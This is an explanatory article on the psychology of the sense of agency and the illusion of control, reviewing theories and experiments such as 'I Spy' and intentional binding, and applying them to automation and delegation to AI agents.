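# The Sense of Agency and the Illusion of Control When People Work with Automation

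## What is the difference between having control and feeling in control?

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the outside world. Someone who flips a switch and sees the lamp come on has this experience, but usually doesn't notice it. Psychologists and neuroscientists study it largely because it can be wrong. People sometimes feel that they caused an event they had nothing to do with, and sometimes cause one without feeling that they did. It is harder to tell what a person caused when a machine is involved. A pilot who confirms a course that the autopilot worked out and an office worker who asks an AI system for a market report have both done something, but how much of the result is their doing is unclear, perhaps even to them.

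Researchers use the word "control" loosely. *A Guide to Constructs of Control* (Skinner, 1996) sorts more than 100 related terms by two distinctions, both of which matter when a machine does part of the work. The first is between objective control, subjective control and experiences of control, and the second is between the agents, means and ends of control.

### Experience, judgement and fact

In the encyclopedia entry *Sense of Agency*, Haggard (2026) separates three things that normally go together. Suppose a woman opens a window to cool a stuffy room. The facts of agency are that she opened the window and that doing so cooled the air. Her sense of agency is her experience of cooling the room by her own action. If a flatmate asks who let the cold in, she forms a judgement of agency, a belief about who did what that she can put into words. The facts can change without changing her sense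 or judgement of agency. If the heating had failed just as she opened the window, the room might have cooled even if she had left the window shut, but she would have felt and said the same.

Some researchers divide the sense of agency into two levels, the feeling of agency and the judgement of agency. The paper *The experience of agency* describes the feeling as automatic and requiring no concepts. The judgement builds on that feeling but also draws on context, background beliefs and social norms. So two people might have the same feeling as they press a key but disagree about whether they caused what followed, because one of them knows that the key is disconnected.

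People seldom ask each other outright whether they did something, except in court. A verdict, as Haggard notes, is in effect a third party's judgement of agency, and it can contradict the defendant's account.

### What would have happened otherwise

The fact of agency is a person's actual influence, meaning how much an outcome would have differed if the person had chosen differently. This definition is counterfactual because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The philosopher David Lewis based a theory of causation on the same idea in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis held that a cause must make a difference "from what would have happened without it".

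A person can cause an outcome without having any influence over whether it happens, as a standard puzzle case shows. Two assassins agree that one or the other will shoot a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing her pull the trigger, holds his fire. The first assassin clearly caused the death, but if she had not acted, her partner would have killed the dictator anyway. She therefore had no influence over whether he died. Lewis explained why she still counts as the cause by looking at the steps in between: the death depended on the bullet in mid-air, and the bullet depended on her aim. Similarly, a driver who brakes a moment before automatic emergency braking would have done so stops the car herself, even though it would have stopped without her.

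Influence also comes in degrees. Suppose someone turns up a dial that makes a bomb more likely to explode, and it explodes. The bomb might have exploded at the lower setting too, so we cannot say that it would not have exploded otherwise, only that the chance would have been much smaller. Lewis widened the definition to cover such cases, and psychologists who study control often use a difference between two probabilities for the same reason.

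In a children's guessing game, an adult holds out two closed fists and the child picks one. The child's choice affects whether she gets a candy only if one fist holds a candy and the other is empty. Cramer, Nickels and DeBlock (2023), in *Perceived Control in Multiple Option Scenarios*, adapted this game for an experiment with students who expected to spend either 2 or 20 minutes on a dull box-filling task. Each student chose one letter from a short row. A and B stood for different lengths of time, but the students didn't know which was which. They rated their control over the time they would get from 0 to 100 per cent, some before choosing and some after. The analysis covered 496 students and excluded those who had misread their options.

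Students who faced one A and one B, so that their choice fully determined the outcome, rated their control at about 26 per cent on average. Students who faced two identical letters, so that their choice had no effect, correctly gave lower ratings of 3 per cent if they answered before choosing and 13 per cent if they answered after. But students who faced four identical letters gave ratings of 22 and 26 per cent, nearly the same as those whose choice determined the outcome. Across all the scenarios, rated control correlated only weakly with actual control (0.14).

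Cramer and colleagues conclude that people who had control generally underrated it and that people who had none overrated it. The claim about underrating is disputable. A student who picks blindly between A and B determines how long she will work but cannot aim for the short task. If "control" means steering towards what one wants, 26 per cent is not an obviously unreasonable answer. The overrating is harder to excuse, because when all four letters are identical, the choice determines nothing.

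### Two ways of being wrong

Felt and actual control combine in four ways.

| | The person feels in control | The person does not feel in control |
|---|---|---|
| **The person has influence** | A driver turns the wheel and the car turns | A player pushes the pointer on a Ouija board and feels it move by itself |
| **The person has no influence** | A gambler throws the dice gently to get a low number | A train passenger watches the stations go by |

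The driver and the passenger are right about whether they are in control. The gambler makes what Haggard calls a false positive error, and the Ouija player makes a false negative one.

In a false negative, a person causes something without feeling that they did. In the nineteenth century, people sat around tables with their hands on the surface and waited for spirits to turn them. The tables did turn, but when Michael Faraday put force gauges between the hands and the wood, he found that the sitters were pushing. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Mind's Self-Portrait*, the psychologist Daniel Wegner called such cases automatisms and counted dowsing and hypnosis among them. Brain damage can cause a lasting version called alien hand syndrome, in which a patient's hand may unbutton her clothes without her feeling that she willed the movement. The error can also concern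 an action's effect rather than the movement itself, as when someone knows she pressed a button but doesn't feel responsible for what it set off.

The illusion of control is the belief that one influences an outcome more than one does, though definitions vary. According to *Who Do I (Not) Ask to Play my Lottery?*, the psychologist Ellen Langer defined it in 1975 as "an expectancy of personal success inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant", while later writers have used the term for beliefs about skill in games of chance, or for rituals meant to bring luck. Langer's definition concerns success, so it would fit a gambler who is merely optimistic and does not think he can affect the dice. The broader definition, based on overestimating one's influence, excludes him but includes people who overrate their part in a failure.

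People can have an illusion of control without being vain. In the experiments in *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, people often reported agency over events they had not influenced, but their reports followed real, though coincidental, correlations between what they did and what they saw.

The table is a simplification, because both control and the feeling of control come in degrees. A rider can feel more or less in control of a horse, and a person can have some influence over an outcome but feel that she has a great deal. Most cases of people working with machines fall between the extremes in this way.

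### From the autopilot to the AI agent

Engineers use levels of automation to describe how much of a task a machine performs. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of AI systems, traces such scales to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who defined ten levels for the remote operation of undersea vehicles. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added types of automation to the single scale of levels, reasoning that automation changes what people do and does not simply replace it.

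*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) divides a flight-simulator task into steps. When another aircraft appears on the planned path, the participant or the system must detect the conflict, decide on a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel, and engage it by pressing a button. The simulator always detected the conflict. At the lowest level of automation, the participant did the rest. At the second level, the system displayed a suitable heading, which the participant set and engaged. At the third, the system also set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button. At the highest level, the system did every step while the participant watched.

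"Having control" is ambiguous at the level where the participant had only a button to press. In the simulator, the command took effect only when she pressed the button, so otherwise the aircraft would have kept its course. She therefore had complete influence over whether the manoeuvre happened, but none over which way the aircraft turned. How much control she had depends on which of the two is meant.

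Pressing a button can also serve a distant goal, as in Haggard's example of a click on a travel website that arranges a trip overseas. Someone who books this way has normally compared the flights and picked one before she clicks. She could instead ask an AI agent, a system that can browse, fill in forms and pay on her behalf, to get her to Lisbon by Friday for under 300 euros. She would then have a great deal of influence over whether she goes but very little over how, because the agent picks the airline and the airport.

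Delegation means handing an AI system a task along with some or all of the decisions in it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, distinguish it from calling a simple software routine because authority and responsibility pass with the task. If the request is broad, the system has to break the goal into parts itself. In the simulator, the steps were fixed, and anyone could see which ones the machine had taken over. But an AI agent may plan its steps only after it receives the request, in which case the person cannot list in advance the decisions she is handing over.

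Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They illustrate each level with the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator plans the research while the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code. A collaborator edits a plan that the agent drafts, keeps some of the work and can take over the rest at any time. A consultant can comment, ask for changes and pause the agent, but cannot take over the work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an approver as having to respond only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot get past. An observer can only monitor. Feng and colleagues stress that the level is a design decision, since the same capable model can be set up to ask before every action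 or to run to the end unattended.

People may ask for different things when they set a goal than when they give instructions. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), participants earned more money for reporting higher die rolls, and could cheat. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and either specified the number it should give for each of the six possible rolls or turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". About 95 per cent were honest when they reported for themselves, about 75 per cent when they wrote the rules, and only about 15 per cent when they used the dial. The scoring may account for part of the gap, since a participant who left the dial near the middle without much thought counted as a partial cheat. Still, anyone who turned it towards profit changed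 what the machine reported without choosing any false numbers. The experiment measured honesty, not felt control, but it shows how people who delegate can still affect the outcome while leaving someone or something else to work out how to produce it.

### Asking people how much control they had

Researchers measure the sense of agency in two main ways. For control ratings, they ask people directly to rate on a scale how much control they had or felt. For time judgements, they ask people to estimate the interval between an action and its effect. This interval tends to seem shorter when the action was voluntary, so many researchers treat the shortening as an indirect sign of the sense of agency.

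Feeling in control is easier to measure than having control. Berberian and colleagues measured the feeling by asking participants, after every nine trials, to rate from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt that they had caused the manoeuvre. They propose that designers use measures of the sense of agency to evaluate automated systems, and remark that air passengers hope their pilot feels in personal control of the aircraft. Passengers presumably also hope that the pilot actually is in control, which is harder to establish because someone has to find out what would have happened under a different choice. In a simulator, that means running the scene again. For the office worker's market report, it means repeating the job with other instructions or with none.

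Ratings of how much control people feel are evidence of their actual influence only if the ratings rise and fall with that influence when a machine does part of the work. Among the students choosing letters, with no machine involved, ratings barely changed with influence. A company that wants to show that people remain in charge of its AI product can put one question to a thousand users in an afternoon, and a high average would look like proof even if those users had little influence.

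## How does the mind produce a feeling of control?

The brain might generate a feeling of control from its own commands to the muscles, so it would be hard to have the feeling without acting. Or people might work out afterwards what they did, much as they work out who left a door open, so circumstances could easily mislead them. Psychologists have built a theory on each idea, and more recent theories combine the two.

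### Comparing a prediction with what happens

The idea that the feeling of control comes from motor commands goes back to the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, who wondered why the world seems to stand still when we move our eyes, even though its image moves across the retina. According to Haggard, Helmholtz argued that the brain uses the command to the eye muscles to predict how the image will shift, and subtracts the predicted motion before we become aware of it.

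The comparator model applies the same subtraction to actions in general. When someone reaches for a cup, the motor areas of her brain send a command to her arm muscles. At the same time, a copy of the command, called the efference copy, goes to an internal model, which holds what the brain has learned about how the arm responds. The internal model uses the copy to predict the path the arm will take. As the arm moves, her eyes, skin and joints supply information about its actual path, and a comparator subtracts this information from the prediction. If nothing remains, she experiences the movement as her own, but if there is a mismatch, her sense of agency weakens or disappears.

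Such predictions let the motor system correct errors faster than it could from feedback alone, as Moore (2016) explains in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* By comparing where the arm is about to go with where it should go, the brain can adjust a command before the movement goes wrong. On this model, the sense of agency is a by-product of the same process.

The model fits the fact that people cannot tickle themselves, since a touch feels weaker when the brain has predicted it. It may also help explain delusions of control in schizophrenia. One patient whom Moore quotes could feel his or her fingers pick up a pen but insisted, "What they do is nothing to do with me." In an experiment Moore describes, participants moved a hand they could see only on video, and the researchers distorted or delayed the picture. Patients with schizophrenia took much longer than healthy participants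 to notice that the video no longer matched their movements. The patients accepted movements that were not quite their own, which looks like the opposite of the delusion, but unreliable predictions could produce both errors.

Haggard sees two difficulties with the comparator model. When an action goes as planned, the comparator's output is zero, and it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience. The model also implies that the brain cancels the events people act to bring about, yet someone who cooks a soufflé tastes it and may well celebrate. So the model explains why an event feels foreign better than why it feels like one's own doing.

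The other difficulty is that people sometimes conclude only afterwards that they did something. Someone alone in a room who hears a crash as she stands up will probably decide that she knocked something over, even though she didn't predict the sound. She reasons as she would about any other event, without using a special signal from her motor system.

### Inferring control from a thought

Wegner built his theory on this kind of inference. In *Apparent Mental Causation*, Wegner and Wheatley (1999) ask the reader to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day. You get the idea that a certain branch is about to move, and it does. A little later it happens again. You would probably begin to feel that you were moving the branch. Wegner and Wheatley argue that people come to feel they control their own arms and legs in much the same way, by thinking of a movement, observing it, and inferring that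 the thought caused it.

The inference that a thought caused an event depends on three conditions, which Wegner and Wheatley call priority, consistency and exclusivity. Priority means that the thought must come before the event, but not too long before. A woman who thinks of tipping soup over her boss, forgets the idea, and does it days later at a dinner party would not feel that she had willed it. Wegner and Wheatley put the longest gap that still produces the feeling at roughly 3 to 30 seconds, based on how long a thought stays in mind. Consistency means that the thought must fit the event. If you thought of a branch moving and a nearby chicken dropped to its knees, you would feel no control over the chicken. Exclusivity means that there must be no other visible cause, such as a lumberjack moving the branch.

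The theory covers lost feelings of control as well as false ones. A dowser's small wrist movements make the rod swing in ways that are hard to predict, so the swing doesn't match any thought the dowser had. Wegner and Fuller instead removed exclusivity, in an experiment where each student had a partner's fingers resting on top of her own. The student tried to answer easy yes-or-no questions by sensing which key her partner wanted to press. The partner was working for the experimenters and heard no questions. The students answered 87 per cent correctly, but attributed 37 per cent of the influence over the answers to their partner.

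Wegner and Wheatley also make the stronger claim that unconscious processes produce both the thought and the action, so it is a mistake to believe that the thought caused the action. The experiments do not establish this, because an inference that is sometimes wrong can still usually be right.

In their best-known test, the "I Spy" experiment, each of 51 students shared a computer mouse with a confederate who posed as another participant. Together they moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 toys from the book *I Spy*, stopping every 30 seconds or so. After each stop, the student marked a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" (0) to "I intended to make the stop" (100). The student also heard words such as "swan" through headphones, supposedly as a mild distraction. On four trials the confederate, following secret instructions, forced the cursor to stop on a particular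 toy. The student heard that toy's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

The students rated these forced stops at 52 on average, close to the 56 they gave to stops the confederate left to them. Ratings were higher when the students heard the word 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop than when they heard it 30 seconds before or 1 second after, as the priority condition predicts. Wegner and Wheatley also checked whether the words alone drew the students towards the toys. When the confederate left the stop to them, they stopped an average of 7.6 centimetres from a toy when they had just heard its name and 7.8 centimetres from it when they had heard the name of something not in the picture, which is no real difference.

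The evidence is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. The confederate could not always force the stop, so only 27 to 40 students provided usable data at each timing, and only 8 did so at all four. The scale is also flawed, because even its lowest point implies that the student had some influence over the stop. The students also had their hands on the moving mouse, so they may have felt that they were contributing to a joint movement, which is less strange than feeling that a thought alone had stopped the cursor.

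"I Spy" seems to have no published direct replication, though several later studies tested the same idea with other tasks. Aarts, Custers and Wegner had people try to stop a square moving across a screen, but the computer could also have stopped it. Participants felt more responsible for the stop when the experimenters had primed them with the square's stopping position. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, count such studies as replications and add that a prompt matching another person's movements can give people some feeling of agency over those movements.

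One finding from brain surgery is hard for both theories to explain. Moore and Fletcher report that researchers stimulated parietal or premotor areas in seven patients. Parietal stimulation gave patients an intention to move, and stronger stimulation made them believe they had moved when they had not. Premotor stimulation made patients move without noticing. Because the patients in the parietal cases did not move, there was no movement for a comparator to check or for an inference to explain. However, the patients could not see their bodies, and Moore and Fletcher expect that seeing a motionless arm would have weakened the impression of having moved.

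### A tone that may or may not come

Moore and Haggard looked for prediction and inference in a single experiment, published as *Awareness of action* (2008). They had participants press a key that sometimes produced a tone, and varied how probable the tone was. They measured temporal binding, the apparent shortening of the interval between an action and its effect. Part of this shortening arises because people usually judge a keypress to have happened slightly later if it produces a tone. Other researchers dispute the use of temporal binding as a sign of agency.

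The trials without a tone were informative because they gave participants nothing to reason back from. When a tone was likely, participants perceived the keypress as later even on these trials, so the shift must have come from a prediction. When a tone was unlikely, the shift appeared only if the tone sounded, so the tone must have changed how participants perceived a keypress that was already over. Moore and Haggard concluded that both processes contribute, and that the predictive part depends on what has happened recently.

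A prediction need not come from the motor system, though. People who have heard a tone follow most of their keypresses can expect the next tone without an efference copy. The experiments in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* suggested that motor prediction plays no part in the shift in the tone's perceived time. Controlling when the tone comes may be enough to produce that shift. It is also hard for experimenters to change an inference without affecting motor processes. *Time for Action* cites a study in which people led to believe that they had no control over events in their lives showed weaker brain activity before they moved.

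### Weighting each cue by its reliability

If several kinds of information feed the sense of agency, the brain needs some way of combining them. Moore and Fletcher borrow an answer from research on perception called cue integration, in which each cue counts in proportion to its reliability. Reliability here means one divided by the variance, where the variance describes how much repeated estimates from that cue scatter:

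weight of a cue = (1 / its variance) ÷ (the sum of 1 / variance over all the cues)

Suppose a box looks 10 centimetres wide but feels 13 centimetres wide, and the standard deviation is 1 centimetre for sight and 2 for touch. The variances are 1 and 4, so the reliabilities are 1 and 0.25, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 13 = 10.6 centimetres. Combining the senses reduces the variance to 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8, lower than that of either sense alone. In dim light, the variance of sight would rise and touch would get more weight.

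The cues for the sense of agency include motor predictions, feedback from the body, what the person was just thinking and who else was present. Expectations also count, and a firm one can outweigh the rest. Moore and Fletcher's theory implies that outside cues should matter most when motor signals are weak. Moore, Wegner and Haggard found this pattern in 2009 when they primed participants with the effect of a movement. The prime influenced temporal binding more when the movement was involuntary. Moore and Fletcher still called the evidence for their theory indirect, and suggested varying the reliability of the cues directly.

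Wolpe, Haggard and colleagues (2013), in *Cue integration and the perception of action in intentional binding*, did this by playing tones of different loudness against background noise. Their 20 volunteers pressed a key, heard a tone a quarter of a second later, and reported the time of one or the other. For keypresses alone, the standard deviation of the reported times was 75 milliseconds. For tones alone, it was 61 milliseconds when the tone was loud and 90 when it was faint. The formula above gives a loud tone about 60 per cent of the weight and a faint one about 41 per cent, so the perceived time of the keypress should shift less towards a faint tone. The measured shift was 39 milliseconds with the loud tone and 32 with the faint one.

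The perceived time of the tone fit the theory less well. A faint tone seemed to shift further towards the keypress than a loud one, as the theory predicts, but only because people who heard a faint tone by itself judged it to be very late. After a keypress, they placed faint and loud tones at about the same time. For the two louder tones, the reports were more scattered when a keypress came first, although combining cues should have made them more consistent. Wolpe and colleagues concluded that cue integration helps to explain the shift in the action but probably not the shift in the tone.

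### Deciding whether the events belong together

The weighting rule describes how to combine two signals but not whether to combine them. You can't use the time of a keypress to estimate when a tone sounded if the tone came from the next room. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* (Legaspi and Toyoizumi, 2019) therefore adds a first step, in which the person weighs whether her action caused the tone or the two events are unrelated. This step is adapted from a model of ventriloquism, in which people judge whether a voice and a moving mouth have a common source. If she judges the events unrelated, she perceives each at the time her senses indicate. If she judges that her action caused the tone, she shifts both perceived times so that the gap between them is closer to the delay she expects, and shifts the less precise one further.

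Legaspi and Toyoizumi's model can explain, without referring to intention, a result that researchers had taken as proof that binding requires intention. In 2002 Haggard and colleagues used magnetic stimulation of the brain to make participants' hands twitch, and played a tone 250 milliseconds later. The interval seemed longer than it was, whereas after a voluntary keypress it seemed shorter. The model shifts the sensed interval towards an expected delay, which Legaspi and Toyoizumi set at 230 milliseconds. People sensed a voluntary keypress about 6 milliseconds late and the tone about 15 milliseconds late, so the sensed interval was about 259 milliseconds and the shift shortened it. They sensed the twitch about 83 milliseconds late, so the sensed interval was only about 182 milliseconds and the shift lengthened it.

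Legaspi and Toyoizumi treat the sense of agency as a person's confidence that her action caused the outcome and that both happened when she perceives them to have happened. This confidence is high when the delay between action and outcome is about what she expects, when she already believed that this kind of action has this kind of effect, and when she senses both events precisely. Legaspi and Toyoizumi therefore predict that even an unintended movement can produce a strong sense of agency. But they chose the expected delay and the strength of the prior belief to fit the data, so the model's fit shows only that it can describe the results.

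Tanaka (2024), in *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling*, tested this kind of model more stringently. In an online experiment, 76 people pressed keys that produced tones after 0, 250 or 500 milliseconds, and Tanaka compared how well 12 models fitted each person's answers. Models that include a judgement about causation fitted best for 56 people, while models that always combine the two signals fitted best for nobody. For 15 people, the best explanation was that they sometimes reported the wrong event, which can look like binding when answers are averaged.

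The detailed results did not fit Legaspi and Toyoizumi's model. Across the group, the expected delay was close to zero, and binding occurred even when the tone came immediately, although an expected delay of 230 milliseconds should have made the events seem further apart. If people expect no delay, the model's explanation of why the interval seems longer after a twitch fails. Tanaka suggests that the explanation could still hold if people learn to expect about 250 milliseconds in experiments that always use that delay. The test covered only judgements of time, so it is still unknown whether the confidence calculated in the model corresponds to anything that people feel.

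The broadest evidence comes from *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 75 studies of temporal binding. The perceived time of the action shifted modestly, and the shift was larger for more voluntary actions. The perceived time of the outcome shifted by a large amount, which also depended on how voluntary the action was, as well as on the delay, how pleasant the outcome was and which sense registered it. A separate analysis of 48 brain-imaging studies linked voluntariness to motor areas, including the cerebellum and premotor cortex, and linked pleasantness and delay to regions outside that network. Zhao and colleagues conclude that motor and non-motor processes together produce the experience of agency. However, the imaging studies did not measure temporal binding, so the match between brain regions and time shifts is an inference. The results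 are also clearer evidence against a purely motor theory than for reasoning after the fact, since a non-motor process can still be predictive.

### When a machine makes the movement

The theories make different predictions when a person gets the result she intended but a machine makes the movement. Suppose a driver wants to park in a narrow space and the car steers itself in. According to the comparator model, she should feel no agency over the steering, even if the result is just what she wanted. She sent no steering command to her arms, so there is no efference copy and no prediction to compare with what happens. If she started the manoeuvre with a button, she should feel agency over pressing it. Once she had learned exactly what the car does next, she might come to feel agency over the parking too, because an internal model can represent a machine as well as a limb. *Measuring embodiment*,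 a review of research on artificial limbs, applies the comparator model to them: a prosthetic hand feels under the wearer's control if it moves as predicted from the wearer's commands.

According to Wegner's theory, the driver should feel that she parked the car, even without pressing a button, if she thinks "now turn in" just before it turns and sees no other cause. A steering wheel that visibly turns by itself would spoil this feeling, and a design that hid the machine's part would strengthen it.

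Cue integration gives a less definite answer. Without a motor command, the driver should rely more on other cues, such as what she was thinking or what the dashboard displays. But the theory does not settle whether her motionless arms are a missing cue, which could leave her sense of agency strong, or a reliable sign that she is not steering, which could make it weak.

According to Legaspi and Toyoizumi, her feeling of control depends on whether she believes that something she did caused the manoeuvre, whether it followed after about the delay she expected, and how precisely she sensed both. An experiment by Dogge and colleagues, which *Mine is Earlier than Yours* describes, comes close to this situation. Participants underwent a passive, involuntary keypress, and a tone followed. If they believed that the keypress caused the tone, the tone seemed to come earlier, though the shift was smaller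 than after a voluntary press. Without that belief there was no shift. The comparator model alone cannot easily explain why the belief mattered, and a theory based only on beliefs about causes cannot easily explain why the shift was larger after a voluntary press.

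## What do time judgements and control ratings measure?

Researchers can study whether the driver of a self-parking car feels in control by asking her to rate her control or by testing her time judgements for temporal binding. Moore calls the experience of agency "thin" because people are hardly aware of it while they act. Experimenters have therefore looked for indirect signs of it, most often temporal binding. More than twenty years after binding was discovered, they still disagree about whether it has anything special to do with agency. People who rate their "control" may be judging several different things, so ratings may be harder to interpret than they look.

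### The clock procedure

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, described temporal binding after an experiment with nine volunteers. Each volunteer watched a clock on a computer screen and pressed a key whenever they liked. The clock's hand went round once every 2.56 seconds. It stopped about two seconds after the keypress, and the volunteer reported where it had been when they pressed the key.

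The basic procedure has four types of trial, in separate blocks of 40:

- The volunteer presses the key, nothing follows, and she reports the time of the keypress.
- She does nothing, hears a tone, and reports the time of the tone.
- She presses the key, a tone follows 250 milliseconds later, and she reports the time of the keypress.
- She presses the key, a tone follows 250 milliseconds later, and she reports the time of the tone.

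The trials with a single event provide a baseline, since people misjudge the time of even an isolated keypress or tone. Haggard and colleagues then repeated the procedure, using a magnetic pulse to the brain to cause the involuntary twitches that Legaspi and Toyoizumi later tried to explain. As a control, they aimed the pulse at another part of the brain, where it made an audible click but caused no movement.

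| Event judged | Error when alone | Error when paired | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary keypress | 6 ms late | 21 ms late | 15 ms later |
| Tone after the keypress | 15 ms late | 31 ms early | 46 ms earlier |
| Involuntary twitch | 83 ms late | 56 ms late | 27 ms earlier |
| Tone after the twitch | 15 ms late | 46 ms late | 31 ms later |
| Click of the magnet | 32 ms late | 25 ms late | 7 ms earlier |
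| Tone after the click | 15 ms late | 7 ms late | 8 ms earlier |

The binding score is the shift of the action minus the shift of the tone, with later shifts counted as positive. For the voluntary keypress it is 15 − (−46) = 61 milliseconds. Comparing intervals gives the same number. If the keypress happens at 0 and the tone at 250, the volunteers placed them at 6 and 265 in the baseline trials, which is 259 milliseconds apart. When both events occurred in the same trial, the volunteers placed them at 21 and 219, which is 198 milliseconds apart, or 61 milliseconds closer than at baseline.

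For the twitch, the score is −27 − 31 = −58, so the judged interval grew by 58 milliseconds relative to the baseline, from 182 to 240. That is still slightly less than the real 250 milliseconds. For the click, the score is 1 millisecond, which is practically zero.

Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain has a specific mechanism for tying intentional actions to their effects, and they called the phenomenon intentional binding. They speculated that the opposite shift after a twitch helps people separate events that their own agency could not have linked.

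### Estimating the interval directly

Many later experiments do not use the clock. The participant presses a key, hears a tone, and estimates the interval in milliseconds or holds down a key for as long as the interval seemed to last. Researchers compare her estimates with those from trials where she only heard two tones or someone else moved her finger. If her estimates are shorter after her own keypresses, they count the difference as binding. This method is simpler than the clock, but researchers cannot tell from it whether the perceived time of the keypress or the tone shifted.

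The two methods also give different results when the delay changes. In a second experiment with the clock, Haggard and colleagues found that the perceived time of the tone shifted 97 milliseconds towards the keypress when the tone always came after 250 milliseconds, but only 11 milliseconds when it always came after 650. When the delays varied unpredictably, the shift at 250 milliseconds fell to 32 milliseconds, and the longer delays produced none. But Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, cite interval experiments that found binding at delays of up to 4 seconds, and in their own experiment binding grew with the delay. Another group, cited by Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024) in *Intentional binding*, found no correlation between people's scores on the two methods.

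Moore and Obhi (2012) reviewed the first decade of research in *Intentional Binding and the Sense of Agency* and found the link between binding and agency compelling, though not fully understood. One experiment they describe is hard to explain without intention. Haggard and Clark had volunteers prepare to press a key, and on some trials used a magnetic pulse to make the finger press it before the volunteers could. The volunteers had intended the movement and a tone still followed it, but binding was much weaker than after an ordinary keypress.

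### Intention or causation

Buehner (2015), in *Awareness of voluntary and involuntary causal actions and their outcomes*, points out that the comparison between keypress and twitch confounded agency with causality. A volunteer's keypress caused the tone, but when the magnet made her hand twitch, the equipment timed the tone from the magnetic pulse, so the twitch did not cause it. The keypress was therefore both intended and a cause, while the twitch was neither, and either difference could explain the results.

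On the rival view, called causal binding, people perceive events as closer together in time whenever they infer that the events share a cause. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) explains that intentional actions would then be one example among many. Hoerl and colleagues (2020) compare binding with another illusion, in which people who believe that one event caused another perceive the supposed cause first, even though the supposed effect came first.

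Two experiments from Cardiff tested whether intention is enough to produce binding and whether it is necessary. In *Causal Binding of Actions to Their Effects* (Buehner and Humphreys, 2009), people anticipating a stimulus responded as if less time had passed when they had caused it than when they had not, though the delay and predictability were the same. Wiesing and Zimmermann take this to mean that an intentional action that causes nothing does not produce binding. In *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* (Buehner, 2012), a machine pressed the button. The interval still seemed shorter, so binding does not require an intention.

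Intention might still strengthen temporal binding. In *The Role of Causality in Temporal Binding*, thirty people estimated the interval between two events. Their estimates were shortest when they had caused the second event themselves, longer when a mechanism had caused it, and longest when the events were unrelated. These results suggest that causation alone produces binding and that acting intentionally strengthens it.

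*Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (Suzuki et al., 2019) found no such strengthening. Participants wore virtual-reality headsets and either pressed a virtual button, watched a recording of their own hand pressing it, or watched the button go down by itself. They then estimated the delay between the button's movement and a tone. Their estimates were shorter after pressing the button than after seeing it move by itself, as usual, but were just as short after watching the recorded hand. In a follow-up experiment, participants reported feeling more agency when they pressed the button themselves, so the feeling of agency changed without a change in binding. Suzuki and colleagues argue that researchers who use binding to study agency must first show an effect larger than causation alone would produce.

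A passive movement is closer to a voluntary movement than a recorded hand is, because the participant's own body moves. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, compared voluntary movements, passive movements and external events, all about equally predictable and each followed by a sound or something visible. Time estimates were no shorter after voluntary movements than after passive ones, but both kinds of movement produced shorter estimates than the external event did. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the way people combine information from their senses and predict when things will happen.

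Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, suspected that the usual procedure itself creates the binding effect. People who only watch or listen lack agency, but they also do not move, and movement can distort the perception of time. Their first experiment deliberately kept this flaw. Forty people either pressed a key that turned a white icon yellow after a short delay, or watched an icon appear and turn yellow by itself. They then reproduced the delay by holding down the space bar. Their reproductions showed the usual binding effect, falling short by an average of 149 milliseconds when they had pressed the key and 79 milliseconds when they had only watched.

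In the second experiment, another 40 people pressed a key in both conditions. In one, the keypress again turned a white icon yellow. In the other, the icon was already changing colour at random, and the keypress triggered one last change that looked like the others. Participants felt responsible for the yellow icon but not for the last random-looking change. Their time judgements hardly differed on average, falling short by 131 milliseconds when they felt responsible and by 143 when they did not. A statistical comparison favoured no effect over an effect of the size earlier studies had found, by about 7 to 1. The ten people with the lowest ratings rated their responsibility at 5 per cent for the random-looking change and 90 per cent for the yellow one, and their time judgements did not differ either.

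The second experiment is also hard to reconcile with causal binding. People who did not think they had caused the last colour change still perceived a shortened interval, so a conscious belief about causation is very unlikely to have shortened it. Gutzeit and colleagues suggest that the mind may compress the time between any events that seem to belong together, such as the parts of one trial.

### A reply from a failed replication

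Wiesing and Zimmermann tried to repeat Suzuki's virtual-reality experiment and got a different result. They had noticed that Suzuki's participants overestimated short delays and underestimated long ones. People who judge a mixture of durations tend to drift towards the average, a tendency called regression to the mean, and this can hide real differences between conditions. So in their first experiment Wiesing and Zimmermann grouped the trials by delay (200, 400 or 800 milliseconds). In the second they mixed the delays, as Suzuki had done. In the third they also replaced a standard recording of a hand with one of the participant's own movements. Each experiment had 26 new participants, whose estimates averaged as follows:

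| Experiment | Participant pressed | Button moved alone | Fake hand pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Delays grouped | 271 ms | 308 ms | 335 ms |
| 2. Delays mixed | 315 ms | 346 ms | 351 ms |
| 3. Delays mixed, own hand recorded | 378 ms | 411 ms | 410 ms |

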